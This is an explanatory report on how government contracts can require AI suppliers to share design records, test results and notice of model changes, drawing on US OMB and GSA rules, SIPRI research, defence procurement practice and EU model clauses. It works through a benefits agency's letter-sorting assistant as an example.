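# Information-Sharing Clauses in Government Contracts for AI Systems That Keep Changing

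## Why a government needs information from its AI supplier after the contract is signed

Information-sharing clauses are terms in a government contract that require a supplier to tell the buyer how it designed an AI system, how well the system performs and what has changed since the buyer approved it. A supplier is any company that provides all or part of an AI system to a government. The AI system is the whole product in use: the model, the instructions and filters around it, the data sources it draws on and the interface that staff see. Governments have long asked for documents when they buy software, but keeping informed about an AI system is harder after the contract is signed, because suppliers keep retraining, reconfiguring and replacing these systems while the contract runs.

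Suppose a benefits agency buys an assistant that reads incoming letters and sorts them into appeals, complaints, changes of address and so on. Staff try it on 2,000 old letters, find that it sorts 96 per cent of them correctly, and approve it. Four months later the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The screen and the invoice look the same, but the new model tends to file handwritten appeals as complaints, and some claimants lose weeks before a caseworker spots the pattern. The supplier has arguably met the contract, which called for an assistant that sorts letters, but the agency tested only the old model.

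### Buying a finished product

An ordinary government purchase runs in one direction. The agency writes down what it needs, invites companies to tender, awards the contract, and tests what arrives before accepting it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the military version into six phases, from the assessment of an operational need to a closing review. The sequence suits large hardware such as the US Air Force's F-35 fighter. Planners conceived it in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011.

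This arrangement relies heavily on the acceptance test, which depends on assumptions that hold fairly well for aircraft and missiles. Engineers can say in advance what good performance is and can find failures by working systematically through the conditions of use. The same input under the same conditions gives a predictable output. A product that passes is therefore likely to keep behaving as it did on the day of the test, apart from wear.

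Software engineers call this one-way sequence linear development, or the waterfall model. Each stage ends before the next begins, and the requirement stays fixed throughout. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, set out the spiral model as an alternative in 1988. In each cycle of this model, a team sets objectives, compares ways of meeting them, looks for the largest risks, and builds a prototype or runs a trial to reduce them. It then produces and checks the next version and uses what it has learned to plan the next cycle. A spiral project could still end with a delivered product, but AI suppliers commonly continue these cycles after delivery. This is iterative development in the full sense, with repeated rounds of design, testing, use and refinement and no fixed final version.

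Some buyers have adapted. In 2024 the British Ministry of Defence made spiral development its default, which it describes as fielding a minimum usable capability quickly and improving it with experience. It also capped digital programmes at three years. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two US defence technology companies with an obvious interest in faster buying, told a House of Commons committee that AI product timelines are much shorter, running to weeks or months. Many suppliers now sell "AI as a service", in which the customer pays for both the product and continuous updates through a cloud platform, so the buyer never receives a finished product to accept.

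### How an accepted system changes

The letter-sorting assistant could become a different system in at least five ways after the agency approves it.

- The supplier installs a new model. It may have little choice, because an upstream developer (a company whose model or component the supplier builds on) has withdrawn the old one. Governments can force a replacement too. In early 2026 all US federal agencies received an order to stop using the technology of Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the Department of Defense over the uses it would permit, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts.
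- The supplier or the upstream developer retrains the existing model on fresh data, perhaps without changing its name.
- Someone edits the standing instructions or the filters. This takes minutes and no training at all, yet a line telling the model to keep its answers short could remove the explanations that caseworkers relied on to catch mistakes.
- The supplier connects new data sources, so that the same model now works from different material.
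- The agency changes the use. Staff who trust the assistant to sort appeals start asking it which appeals are urgent. Every component is as it was at acceptance, but nobody has tested this task.

The agency can plainly see only the change of use. Any version put into government use counts as a release, even if it differs from the last one by a single setting. An agency could use several releases in a year while believing it had one product.

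### What the supplier knows, and what nobody knows

The agency sees only the system's outputs, while the supplier knows which model the system uses and when it plans to change that model. The supplier also has its own test results, complaints from other customers and a record of the repairs it has tried. If the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract, rents the model from an upstream developer that shares little, it may not have this information to pass on.

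Even full disclosure would leave much unknown. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, are hard to apply to machine learning, so engineers judge reliability mainly through simulations and trials in use. Goussac and Boulanin point out that these tests give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails. The models are also opaque, and engineers who cannot explain how an input led to an output have trouble finding the source of a failure. In the example, neither the supplier nor the agency knew how the new model would treat handwritten appeals until people had sent some in. Some of the information the buyer needs emerges only during use, so the supplier cannot provide it all in a single handover of documents at signature.

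A performance target does not close the gap either, as some arithmetic on the agency's own test shows. At 96 per cent, the old release got 80 of the 2,000 letters wrong. Let *f* be the number of those errors that a new release fixes, and *r* the number of regressions, which are letters that the old release sorted correctly and the new one gets wrong. The change in accuracy is

(*f* − *r*) / 2,000.

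If the new release fixes all 80 old errors and makes 80 new ones, its score is still 96 per cent. If its score rises to 97 per cent, it makes 60 errors, all of which could be regressions and all of which could involve appeals. Either release would satisfy a contract that demands "at least 96 per cent". The agency could discover the problem by comparing results letter by letter, but only if it knows there is a new release, and it will look in the right place sooner if it knows what the supplier changed.

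A contract cannot describe every future version of an AI system in advance, because the next model may not exist at signature and nobody can list the faults of a system that hasn't been built. A ban on all changes would leave known defects and security holes unfixed, and it would fail anyway once the upstream developer switched off the old model. Economists call an agreement that cannot provide for every future event an incomplete contract. The usual remedy is to agree on a procedure for handling what cannot be settled in advance. Here that procedure consists largely of rules about information: who must tell whom about what, how soon, and what the recipient may then do.

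Paying for results and leaving the engineering to the supplier is a reasonable alternative, and it works best where mistakes come to light quickly and do little harm. For example, if a change of address is misfiled, the agency soon finds out because its mail is returned. Where errors are rare, hidden or serious, the agency may learn of them only after the harm is done, and deducting money from the supplier's next invoice doesn't help a claimant who has missed a deadline.

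### The SIPRI argument

Goussac and Boulanin argue for information sharing as part of a larger case about military procurement. States have endorsed principles of responsible military AI, such as reliability, traceability and accountability, but these principles have no effect on a weapon or a planning tool until someone turns them into specifications. That can happen during procurement, when design decisions that govern later use are often made and the contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. The measures they propose for this stage include information sharing between suppliers and militaries "in the design and improvement" of AI capabilities, which they say serves safety and reliability. Sharing information during improvement is especially important when a system keeps changing. They also suggest that contracts require suppliers to share the documents government lawyers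 need to reassess a capability as it evolves.

The argument is plausible but has little empirical support. The report draws on policy documents, research literature, interviews and a closed workshop, and it does not measure whether militaries that receive more information have fewer failures. It covers AI in military operations but not support functions such as logistics and personnel. The reasoning also applies to civilian agencies, because it depends on iterative development and opaque models, and a benefits office has to deal with both.

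Goussac and Boulanin qualify their own proposal by warning that "demanding assurances is not the same as independently verifying them". A supplier's test report can be honest and complete but still wrong about the buyer's circumstances. They conclude that a state needs its own technical experts, or access to trusted outside evaluators, to check what the supplier says, which shifts part of the burden back to the government. An information-sharing clause adds very little safety if nobody in the receiving office can understand what the supplier sends, and the same report lists a shortage of skilled workers among the difficulties that militaries already have with AI procurement.

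### Memos for agencies, clauses for suppliers

In the United States, memos and contract clauses govern how civilian agencies and their AI suppliers share information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues memos that tell federal agencies how to buy. The memos themselves place no duties on a supplier, which takes on duties when it signs a contract containing an agency's clause.

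OMB's first memo devoted to buying AI, M-24-18, dates from September 2024. It governed agencies' own procurement and created no obligations for contractors (Young, 2024, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memo, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 on 3 April 2025.

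M-25-22 remains an instruction to agencies, and its wording is stronger on some subjects than on others. Under the text in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), agencies *must* include terms that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system, for instance every quarter or twice a year. OMB only *encourages* them to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier return to the previous version if the new one falls short. Agencies *should consider* asking for advance notice of new features or components where relevant. The benefits agency could therefore obey the memo and still not be told that its model had been replaced. Its quarterly evaluation might catch the misfiled appeals, but up to three months late.

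The memo also does not cover intelligence agencies, any AI that forms part of a national security system, or common commercial products, such as word processors, that include AI as an extra feature. Military buyers have had separate guidance. A 2022 Department of Defense plan called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring.

### The GSA clause

The most detailed US attempt to turn such instructions into duties for suppliers comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the federal government uses to buy goods and services. Its clause, GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026.

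GSA published the first draft on 6 March, attached to a routine update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. JD Supra (2026) reported that the draft covered not only AI that a company provided to the government but also AI that a company used while doing government work. Industry objected strongly. On 17 June GSA published a rewritten draft, retitled *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and took comments until 3 August. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), this version applied where a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, would process government data.

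GSA received more than 75 comments and issued the final text on 28 September. It now applies only when the government is buying AI (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It doesn't cover a contractor's internal tools unless the government receives or accesses them, or the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) decides otherwise. GSA also cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", a requirement that stems from an executive order of July 2025. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to that cut with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw provisions that could keep technology companies out of the public market.

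Whether the clause covers the letter-sorting assistant depends on how the supplier built it. The law firm Wiley's alert of October 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems and document or productivity tools among the products covered, if the language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. The clause therefore covers an assistant built on a large language model but not one that sorts letters with an older kind of classifier, even though the supplier can also retrain or replace that classifier without telling the agency. In another respect the clause is wider than M-25-22, because an office program with a prominent AI writing feature could be exempt from the memo as a common commercial product and still come under the clause.

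The title refers to safeguarding data, and much of the text covers what suppliers may do with government information. The text also requires suppliers to document their systems, give notice of changes and allow government testing.

The clause is a class deviation, an authorised departure from an agency's own purchasing regulations that the agency can use before it completes formal rulemaking. GSA added the clause to an earlier memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which explains that contracting officers may use a deviation at once and must use it from its effective date. For this clause, that date was 19 October 2026. The clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after a further round of public comment. GSA had set no dates for that rulemaking when it issued the clause. Suppliers therefore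 have binding duties under any contract that contains the clause, but GSA can drop it from future contracts by memo.

The deviation governs GSA's own procurements, including the government-wide contracts through which other agencies order. An agency that buys by another route has to write its own terms. Contracts already in force do not change automatically. Under the rules Koses sets out, a contracting officer may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something of value in return. A benefits agency that bought its assistant through GSA in the summer of 2026 would have to renegotiate its contract, and perhaps pay, to add the supplier duties that were standard for a buyer in November.

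## Design records the supplier must hand over

If a contract only requires the supplier to "document the system", a sales brochure could satisfy it. The buyer therefore has to name each document as a deliverable, an item the supplier must hand over, and state what it must contain. Many AI companies already write model cards, which look suitable. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short report on a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. Some developers also publish system cards, which cover the filters and other safeguards around a model.

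The card for the general-purpose model inside the benefits agency's letter-sorting assistant would contain nothing about the supplier's own instructions, the agency's letters or its claimants' handwriting. The agency therefore needs records of the whole assistant, and the prime contractor has to write most of them, using whatever the upstream developer will share.

### What each record can answer

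The agency can use a statement of intended use and known limits to check whether its plans fall within what the supplier designed and tested. If the supplier built the assistant for typed letters, the agency learns before it signs that using it on handwritten appeals is risky. Staff can also cite the statement when a manager proposes using the assistant to rank appeals by urgency. But the statement can cover only limits already found, and the supplier has commercial reasons to word it broadly before a sale and narrowly after a failure.

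To connect a failure with a release, the agency must know exactly which model was running. Upstream developers often give each version a dated identifier, such as Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). One identifier may not be enough. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a single weapon system can contain separate AI components for combining sensor data, recognising patterns and navigating. Hardware matters too, because the same model can perform differently on a small device in the field than in a data centre. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, describe a fuller inventory called an AI bill of materials, which adds datasets and training settings to the usual list of software components. The agency can use an inventory to see that something has changed, but it needs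 other evidence to judge whether the change matters.

A record of where the training data came from helps the agency judge whether the model was trained on cases like the agency's own. Models that anyone can download may still come without this record. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the GSA clause separates open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, from fully open models, whose training data and code are public as well. Even a complete record leaves the model's behaviour uncertain, because a model trained on a million handwritten pages could still misread the claimants' appeals.

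The standing instructions and filters are the easiest record to supply, because they are mostly text the supplier already has. If the assistant starts behaving differently while the model stays the same, the agency can often find out why by comparing two versions line by line. However, the agency can't tell from the text alone how a model will follow it, because two models can respond quite differently to the same sentence.

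The supplier needs to hand over its test methods along with the results. The agency can learn little from the assistant's 96 per cent score until it knows who chose the 2,000 letters, how many there were of each kind, what counted as correct, and whether the supplier tested the whole assistant or just the model inside it. Suppose the sample included 40 handwritten appeals and the assistant sorted 36 of them correctly. That is 90 per cent, but with so few letters the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 77 and 96 per cent. A good report would give the number of letters as well as the percentage, though it still couldn't cover conditions that nobody tested.

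*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense's AI office and two research organisations, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. It defines risk as the combination of the severity of the resulting mishap and the probability that it will happen. An entry in the assistant's record of known hazards might therefore read "files an appeal as a complaint", followed by the consequence (a missed deadline), an estimate of how often it happens, and the control (a caseworker checks every complaint within two days). From such a record, the agency can learn which failures the supplier has planned for, but not which ones the supplier failed to foresee.

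Separate records can hide a problem that none of them covers. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software passes a conventional security test, but neither the board nor the testers have checked whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. The researchers propose an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. This makes gaps easier to find, because readers can see which claims have no evidence. Suppliers could reuse their existing safety and security documents as evidence.

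### How a US defence contract orders a document

The US Department of Defense has an established four-step process for turning a request for information into a deliverable. For example, a Navy office buying a system to recognise vessels in camera images could use it to obtain a test report.

1. The statement of work, the part of the contract that describes the supplier's tasks, requires the supplier to test the system. This has to come first, because a contract that orders a report without ordering the tests may get a very short report.
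2. The Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL), a form attached to the contract, gives the test report its own entry, with a title, a reference to the task and the office that will receive it.
3. The entry cites a data item description, a standard sheet that fixes the report's content and format. The Navy office can strike out parts it doesn't need, but it cannot use the list to demand more than the description contains.
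4. The entry also sets the schedule: when the first report is due, how often later ones follow, and whether the government must approve each one.

The schedule matters most for a system that keeps changing. If the entry asks for one report 60 days after award, even an excellent report will describe a release that the Navy office may stop using within months. An annual report is little better when the supplier updates the system every six weeks. The entry could instead require a report a fixed number of days before each release goes into use, and the contract could define a release to include changes to settings and filters.

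The limit on adding content is also a problem for AI, because a description written for ordinary software may have no place for training data. One way around this is to use a deliberately general description. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, points to the one for technical reports and studies, whose content a programme can customise.

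### What to ask an AI supplier for

Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center, wrote the paper because acquisition staff had little guidance on what an AI supplier's documents should contain. Programmes commonly list a software development plan, but these plans have no common structure. Several military standards for software documents have been dropped, partly because they assumed waterfall development.

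Nagy recommends a separate AI development plan. The recommendation came from a two-year project funded by the Navy's ordnance safety office. Researchers mocked up the development of a system with two package-delivery robots to work out what a buyer should ask at each stage. A planner chose the robots' routes by weighing crime, weather and human factors, and a simulation produced training data with five classes and 17 attributes.

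The resulting plan has five documents. A justification report explains why the task needs AI and why the system needs its proposed level of autonomy. A best practices report covers the structure of the training data and how closely it matches the inputs the system will receive in use. The others are a measurement report, a report on readiness for testing, and tables of missing and sparse classes, which are categories with no or very few training examples.

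A buyer without a technical background can ask many of the questions, such as whether the training data came from real events or a simulation, whether an independent party will review it, and whether ordinary code could do the job. Nagy offers a test for the last question. If the training set already contains every case that will ever occur, the supplier should write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning.

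Nagy calls confidence in training data the "Achilles heel" of buying AI, and his plan gives it far more attention than a general software plan would. However, the evidence for the plan is a mock-up and an engineer's judgement, and it includes no comparison between programmes that used the plan and programmes that didn't. The plan also better suits a supplier that trains its own model, because a prime contractor that rents a large language model may not know which classes were sparse in the upstream developer's data. The buyer could then ask for the same table for the *test* data, which would at least show that the supplier had tested the model on only 40 handwritten appeals.

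### Guidance outside the documents that programmes use

A good list of questions helps only if the people writing contracts come across it. Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, examined whether people using the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department of Defense's main route for buying software, would do so. The pathway has a planning phase, in which staff write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, and an execution phase, in which software is repeatedly built and delivered.

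The researchers devised two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software, and broke each into steps. They followed both through the planning documents and reviews, recording whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs. The pathway consistently supported modular development and general cybersecurity. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding what should trigger retraining, and handling performance drift. These are largely the subjects a buyer of a changing system needs records on.

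Guidance on some of these subjects exists elsewhere. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that staff may need to consult. Five deal specifically with AI, and all five are classed as supplemental. One of them, OMB's M-25-22, doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, so a weapons programme would have even less to draw on. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020. A diligent programme office could collect the scattered advice and write a good CDRL, but an office could also follow the core instruction and never ask where the training data came from.

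The study compares policy texts using hypothetical purchases, so it can't show how often real offices miss the supplemental guidance or what harm results. It proposes only adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and changing documents that programmes already have to write. This seems sensible, since staff would probably not read a separate twenty-first document either.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish their expectations before any particular purchase, including acceptable error rates, documentation requirements and testing protocols. Suppliers could then design their systems and records to match. Early notice is particularly important for training data records, because a company that kept no log while assembling a dataset may be unable to reconstruct one when a contract requires it two years later.

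### Why weapons lawyers need the documents again

Military lawyers depend on many of the same records. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask what the weapon is for, how it works and what effects the military can foresee, including whether its users can direct it at military targets.

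Lawyers can learn much of what they need to know about a conventional missile from its accuracy and blast figures, which stay valid until the design changes. With a machine-learning system, they rely heavily on test results, which describe only the release that was tested.

Suppose a drone's software recognises military trucks reliably in desert trials, and the lawyers approve it for use in similar terrain. The supplier then retrains the software to find trucks under camouflage netting. The retrained software finds more trucks but also begins to mistake farm vehicles under tarpaulins for military ones. The airframe, the warhead and the product name are the same, but the lawyers' opinion rests on error rates that no longer apply. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to also review weapons they modify after approval.

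To decide whether the approval still stands, the lawyers need a description of the change, new error rates for each kind of object and terrain, and any revised limits on use. The supplier usually holds most of this information, which is why Goussac and Boulanin want contracts to require the supplier to share it as the capability evolves. Without that requirement, the supplier could charge for the documents or decline to provide them, even when troops already have the retrained drone. The documents also have to be clear enough for the lawyers to understand without an engineer's help.

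### Three sets of civilian terms

OMB's memo M-26-04, from December 2025, lists the documents US agencies should get for large language models. The memo carries out the executive order on "unbiased AI", so the documents are meant to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, rather than its safety in general. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency that needs more can ask about training, system instructions, bias tests and changes made by third parties. The memo discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as model weights. The benefits agency could collect everything on the minimum list and still have no test results for its own letters.

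The GSA clause places duties on the supplier itself, and these duties changed between drafts. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the March draft let the government request system documentation in line with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, information on known biases, and the data it needed for its own impact assessments. The June draft gave the supplier 120 days from starting work to disclose every language model it used, unless the contract set another date, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The supplier also had 30 days from the award to disclose whether it had configured a model to comply with foreign rules. The 120-day limit would have let an agency use an assistant for almost four months before learning which model it ran on. The June draft also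 exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes.

Under the final text, a supplier must provide guidance and documentation wherever compliance depends on how the agency configures the model. When it replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor and its documentation. Zava also describes a duty covering agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps. The supplier must provide summaries of the system's recorded intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and its "model routing decisions". The routing record is useful because some products send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a larger model, so two letters sorted a minute apart may have gone through different models. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records.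 Under the clause, a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". These duties don't require a fixed set of design records for every release, so an agency that wants training-data origins or a hazard record should name them in its order.

The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI have more extensive written requirements, but public buyers can choose whether to use them. A group of procurement specialists convened by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. A full set covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set covers the rest. The full set requires the supplier to deliver technical documentation and instructions for use with the system, and to update them with every substantial modification.

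The AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance, or one that alters its intended purpose, so a supplier that had planned its quarterly retraining could argue that it didn't owe new documents. The Act's recitals list classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, which need not count as high-risk, so a European benefits agency would probably start from the lighter set of EU clauses for such a system. The EU clauses leave delivery times to the main contract, so a buyer that borrows them still needs something like the CDRL's schedule.

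### What developers publish without a contract

Buyers could skip some of this drafting if developers published enough on their own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to use after release. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers have since changed the indicators and the group of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

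The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by candidly describing a poor model. The differences between companies' scores matter more to a buyer than the average. A prime contractor that builds on IBM's model can fill in much of its training-data record from public documents, while one that builds on xAI's must negotiate for the same facts or leave the entry blank. Companies can also stop publishing at any time. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the two editions, and an agency that had relied on Meta's public documents would have had no contractual right to the missing information.

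### A delivery list over three releases

The letter-sorting assistant shows how a contract could require fresh records without ordering everything again each time. Let *M* stand for the model, *I* for its instructions and filters, *S* for its data sources and *U* for the use the agency makes of it. Each record depends on some of these. If *D*(*r*) is the set of things that record *r* depends on, and *C* is the set of things that a release changes, the supplier must renew the record whenever the two sets overlap:

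*D*(*r*) ∩ *C* ≠ ∅.

Release 1 is the version the agency first approves. In release 2, the supplier adds an instruction to keep explanations under 20 words. In release 3, the supplier installs a new model but does not change the instructions.

| Record | Depends on | Release 1 | Release 2 (*I* changes) | Release 3 (*M* changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | *U* | Deliver | Carries over | Carries over |
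| Known limits | *M, I, S, U* | Deliver | Renew | Renew |
| Model and version inventory | *M, I, S* | Deliver | Renew | Renew |
| Training-data origin | *M* | Deliver | Carries over | Renew |
| Instructions and filters | *I* | Deliver | Renew | Carries over |
| Test methods and results | *M, I, S, U* | Deliver | Renew | Renew |
| Known hazards | *M, I, S, U* | Deliver | Renew | Renew |

The supplier must renew five records because of the new instruction in release 2. One is the hazard record, since caseworkers may catch fewer misfiled appeals when the explanations are shorter.

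Release 3 keeps the text of the instructions, but the new model may follow them differently, and the repeated tests have to detect any change. The supplier should test on the same letters as before and review the hazard record, because all the estimates there of how often failures occur are based on the old model.

The rule saves the supplier only four deliveries, reducing the total from 21 to 17, and those four are among the ones that require the least work. The supplier must still repeat the tests and the hazard review every time. A contract could allow a smaller test when only the instructions change, but that test would miss some regressions.

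A record should carry over to a new release only when the supplier confirms in writing that nothing the record depends on has changed, and gives the model's identifier. Otherwise an upstream developer could retrain the model under the same name, and the agency would keep an old training-data record on file for a new model. If the upstream developer won't confirm that the model is the same, the supplier should enter "unknown", and the agency should test the release as though the model were new.

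## Notice of changes and time to test a replacement

A supplier could update every record on the delivery list but send the updates the morning after a new model goes live, leaving the agency no time to use them. The contract therefore also needs a change clause that specifies which changes the supplier must report, when the deadline starts to run, what the notice must contain, how long the old version stays available and whether the agency may refuse the new one.

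Paragraph (i) of the GSA clause requires the supplier to tell the government about certain material changes within seven calendar days of identifying them, Will reports. These are changes that increase bias, weaken guardrails or degrade the performance or truthfulness of outputs. Zava describes a companion duty that applies before a supplier discontinues or replaces a model. The supplier must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

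### Deciding what counts as a change

A contract can define a reportable change by what the supplier did or by what happened to the outputs. GSA's June draft used both methods. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, quotes the wording in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The draft required suppliers to give 30 days' written notice before planned events such as adding, replacing or materially changing a model, changing the company that develops or hosts it, reducing the protection of government data, or altering the model to comply with another country's rules. A separate seven-day reporting duty depended on how a change affected the outputs.

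A buyer needs both a list of events that require notice and a test based on a change's effects. For the letter-sorting assistant, the list would require notice as soon as the supplier planned to install a new model, even if the model turned out to be better. The list would probably miss a new instruction to keep explanations short, because the model stays the same. The effects test covers that instruction and any other cause of harm, but only after somebody has measured the harm.

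The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also required 30 days' notice before planned material changes to the AI systems a supplier had disclosed and before a new company joined the supply chain. Neither Will nor Zava mentions such advance notice in describing the final clause. Because the seven-day notice gives no advance warning, an agency should check the contract for an advance-notice requirement before signing and write one into the order if it is missing.

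The threshold for the seven-day notice also seems to have risen. The March draft required notice of any change to the service that "materially" increased bias or lowered guardrails or performance. The final text, as Will quotes it, requires notice of a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other listed effects. A supplier can now argue that it had nothing to report because either the change or its effect was small. Neither version sets a numerical threshold for "materially", so the supplier first decides whether a change must be reported, and the agency can dispute that decision only if it learns of the change some other way.

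An honest supplier could easily misjudge a change that raises the assistant's overall score but lowers its accuracy on handwritten appeals from 90 to 80 per cent. A contract could prevent this by setting a limit on the fall in accuracy for each kind of letter, such as three percentage points. The test would need enough letters of each kind to make that limit reliable, since with only 40 handwritten appeals, one extra error lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

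Small changes are harder to catch because each one can stay under the limit. Let *A*₀ be the accuracy of the release the agency approved, *A*ₖ the accuracy of the *k*-th release after it, and *t* the fall that triggers a notice. A supplier that compares each release with the one before it reports only if

*A*ₖ₋₁ − *A*ₖ ≥ *t*.

If *t* is one percentage point and each of eight monthly releases loses 0.3 points, the supplier never has to send a notice. The assistant meanwhile drops from 96 to 93.6 per cent, which on the agency's 2,000 test letters means 128 errors instead of 80. The contract should instead compare each release with the approved one:

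*A*₀ − *A*ₖ ≥ *t*.

Under this rule, the fourth release triggers a notice because the total loss has reached 1.2 points by then. The agency and the supplier would need to keep the original test letters and results until the contract ends.

In its request for comments on the June draft, GSA asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control of a model, where changes "could covertly affect" outputs or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. Crowell & Moring list this among five questions that GSA put to industry. A duty to notify does little against a company that wants to hide a change, so the agency has to rely on its own tests to detect one.

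### When the seven days begin

Suppose 50 handwritten appeals reach the benefits agency each week. The old release misfiles five of them and the new one misfiles ten. If the supplier takes six weeks to identify the problem and then uses all seven days allowed for notice, the agency hears about it after seven weeks, by which time the new release has misfiled 35 more appeals than the old one would have. Cutting the notice deadline from seven days to one would prevent about four of those errors, while finding the fault after one week instead of six would prevent 25.

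The length of the deadline therefore matters much less than how quickly the supplier looks for faults, and paragraph (i) gives it little incentive to look. A supplier that tests every release thoroughly will identify more faults, and have to send more notices, than one that hardly tests. The buyer can correct this by requiring the supplier to run an agreed test within, say, five days of each release and to send the results whatever they are. The contract could also count the deadline from when the supplier identified the fault or reasonably should have.

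Contractors object that they often can't see changes made upstream. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that a prime contractor using another company's model will often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the duties to information "known to, or reasonably discoverable by" the contractor, based on what the developer or host has disclosed. The request is fair, since no company can report what it has no means of knowing. The limit would also have helped the agency, because a contractor that never read the developer's release notes could hardly claim that their contents were not reasonably discoverable.

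"Identifying" is also vague. A caseworker's complaint, an engineer's suspicion and a completed investigation could each count as identifying a problem, and they could come weeks apart. A supplier has reason to prefer the last as its starting point. A contract could instead use a dated event, such as the opening of an internal fault ticket.

A missed notice can start another deadline, because the final clause gives a contractor 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The June draft had covered any known breach, and the Coalition had complained that officials would receive many trivial notices. The narrower duty is more manageable, but it again relies on the supplier's view of what is material.

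### What belongs in the notice

Both drafts required the seven-day notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and any new limitations, trade-offs or possible harms the supplier had identified. Zava gives much the same list for the final version. The list is sensible, but a supplier could arguably satisfy it by writing that it had upgraded the model to improve speed, run its standard tests, and seen slightly lower accuracy on some types of document, which would give a caseworker nothing to act on.

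The agency needs to know that handwritten appeals are affected, that the error rate has doubled, and that the new model took over at 6 p.m. on 3 March. The contract should therefore also require the supplier to provide the identifiers of the old and new releases, the time of the switch, test results for each kind of letter, and a statement of whether it can restore the old release. The time of the switch is especially valuable because it lets staff pull every letter the assistant has sorted since then, check the ones filed as complaints, and restore the rights of claimants who missed a deadline, even if the notice arrives late.

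### Running the old and new models side by side

While the old and new models are both available, the agency can run the same letters through both and read only the ones where they disagree. If the models disagree on 150 of 2,000 letters and a caseworker needs four minutes for each of the 150, the reading takes ten hours.

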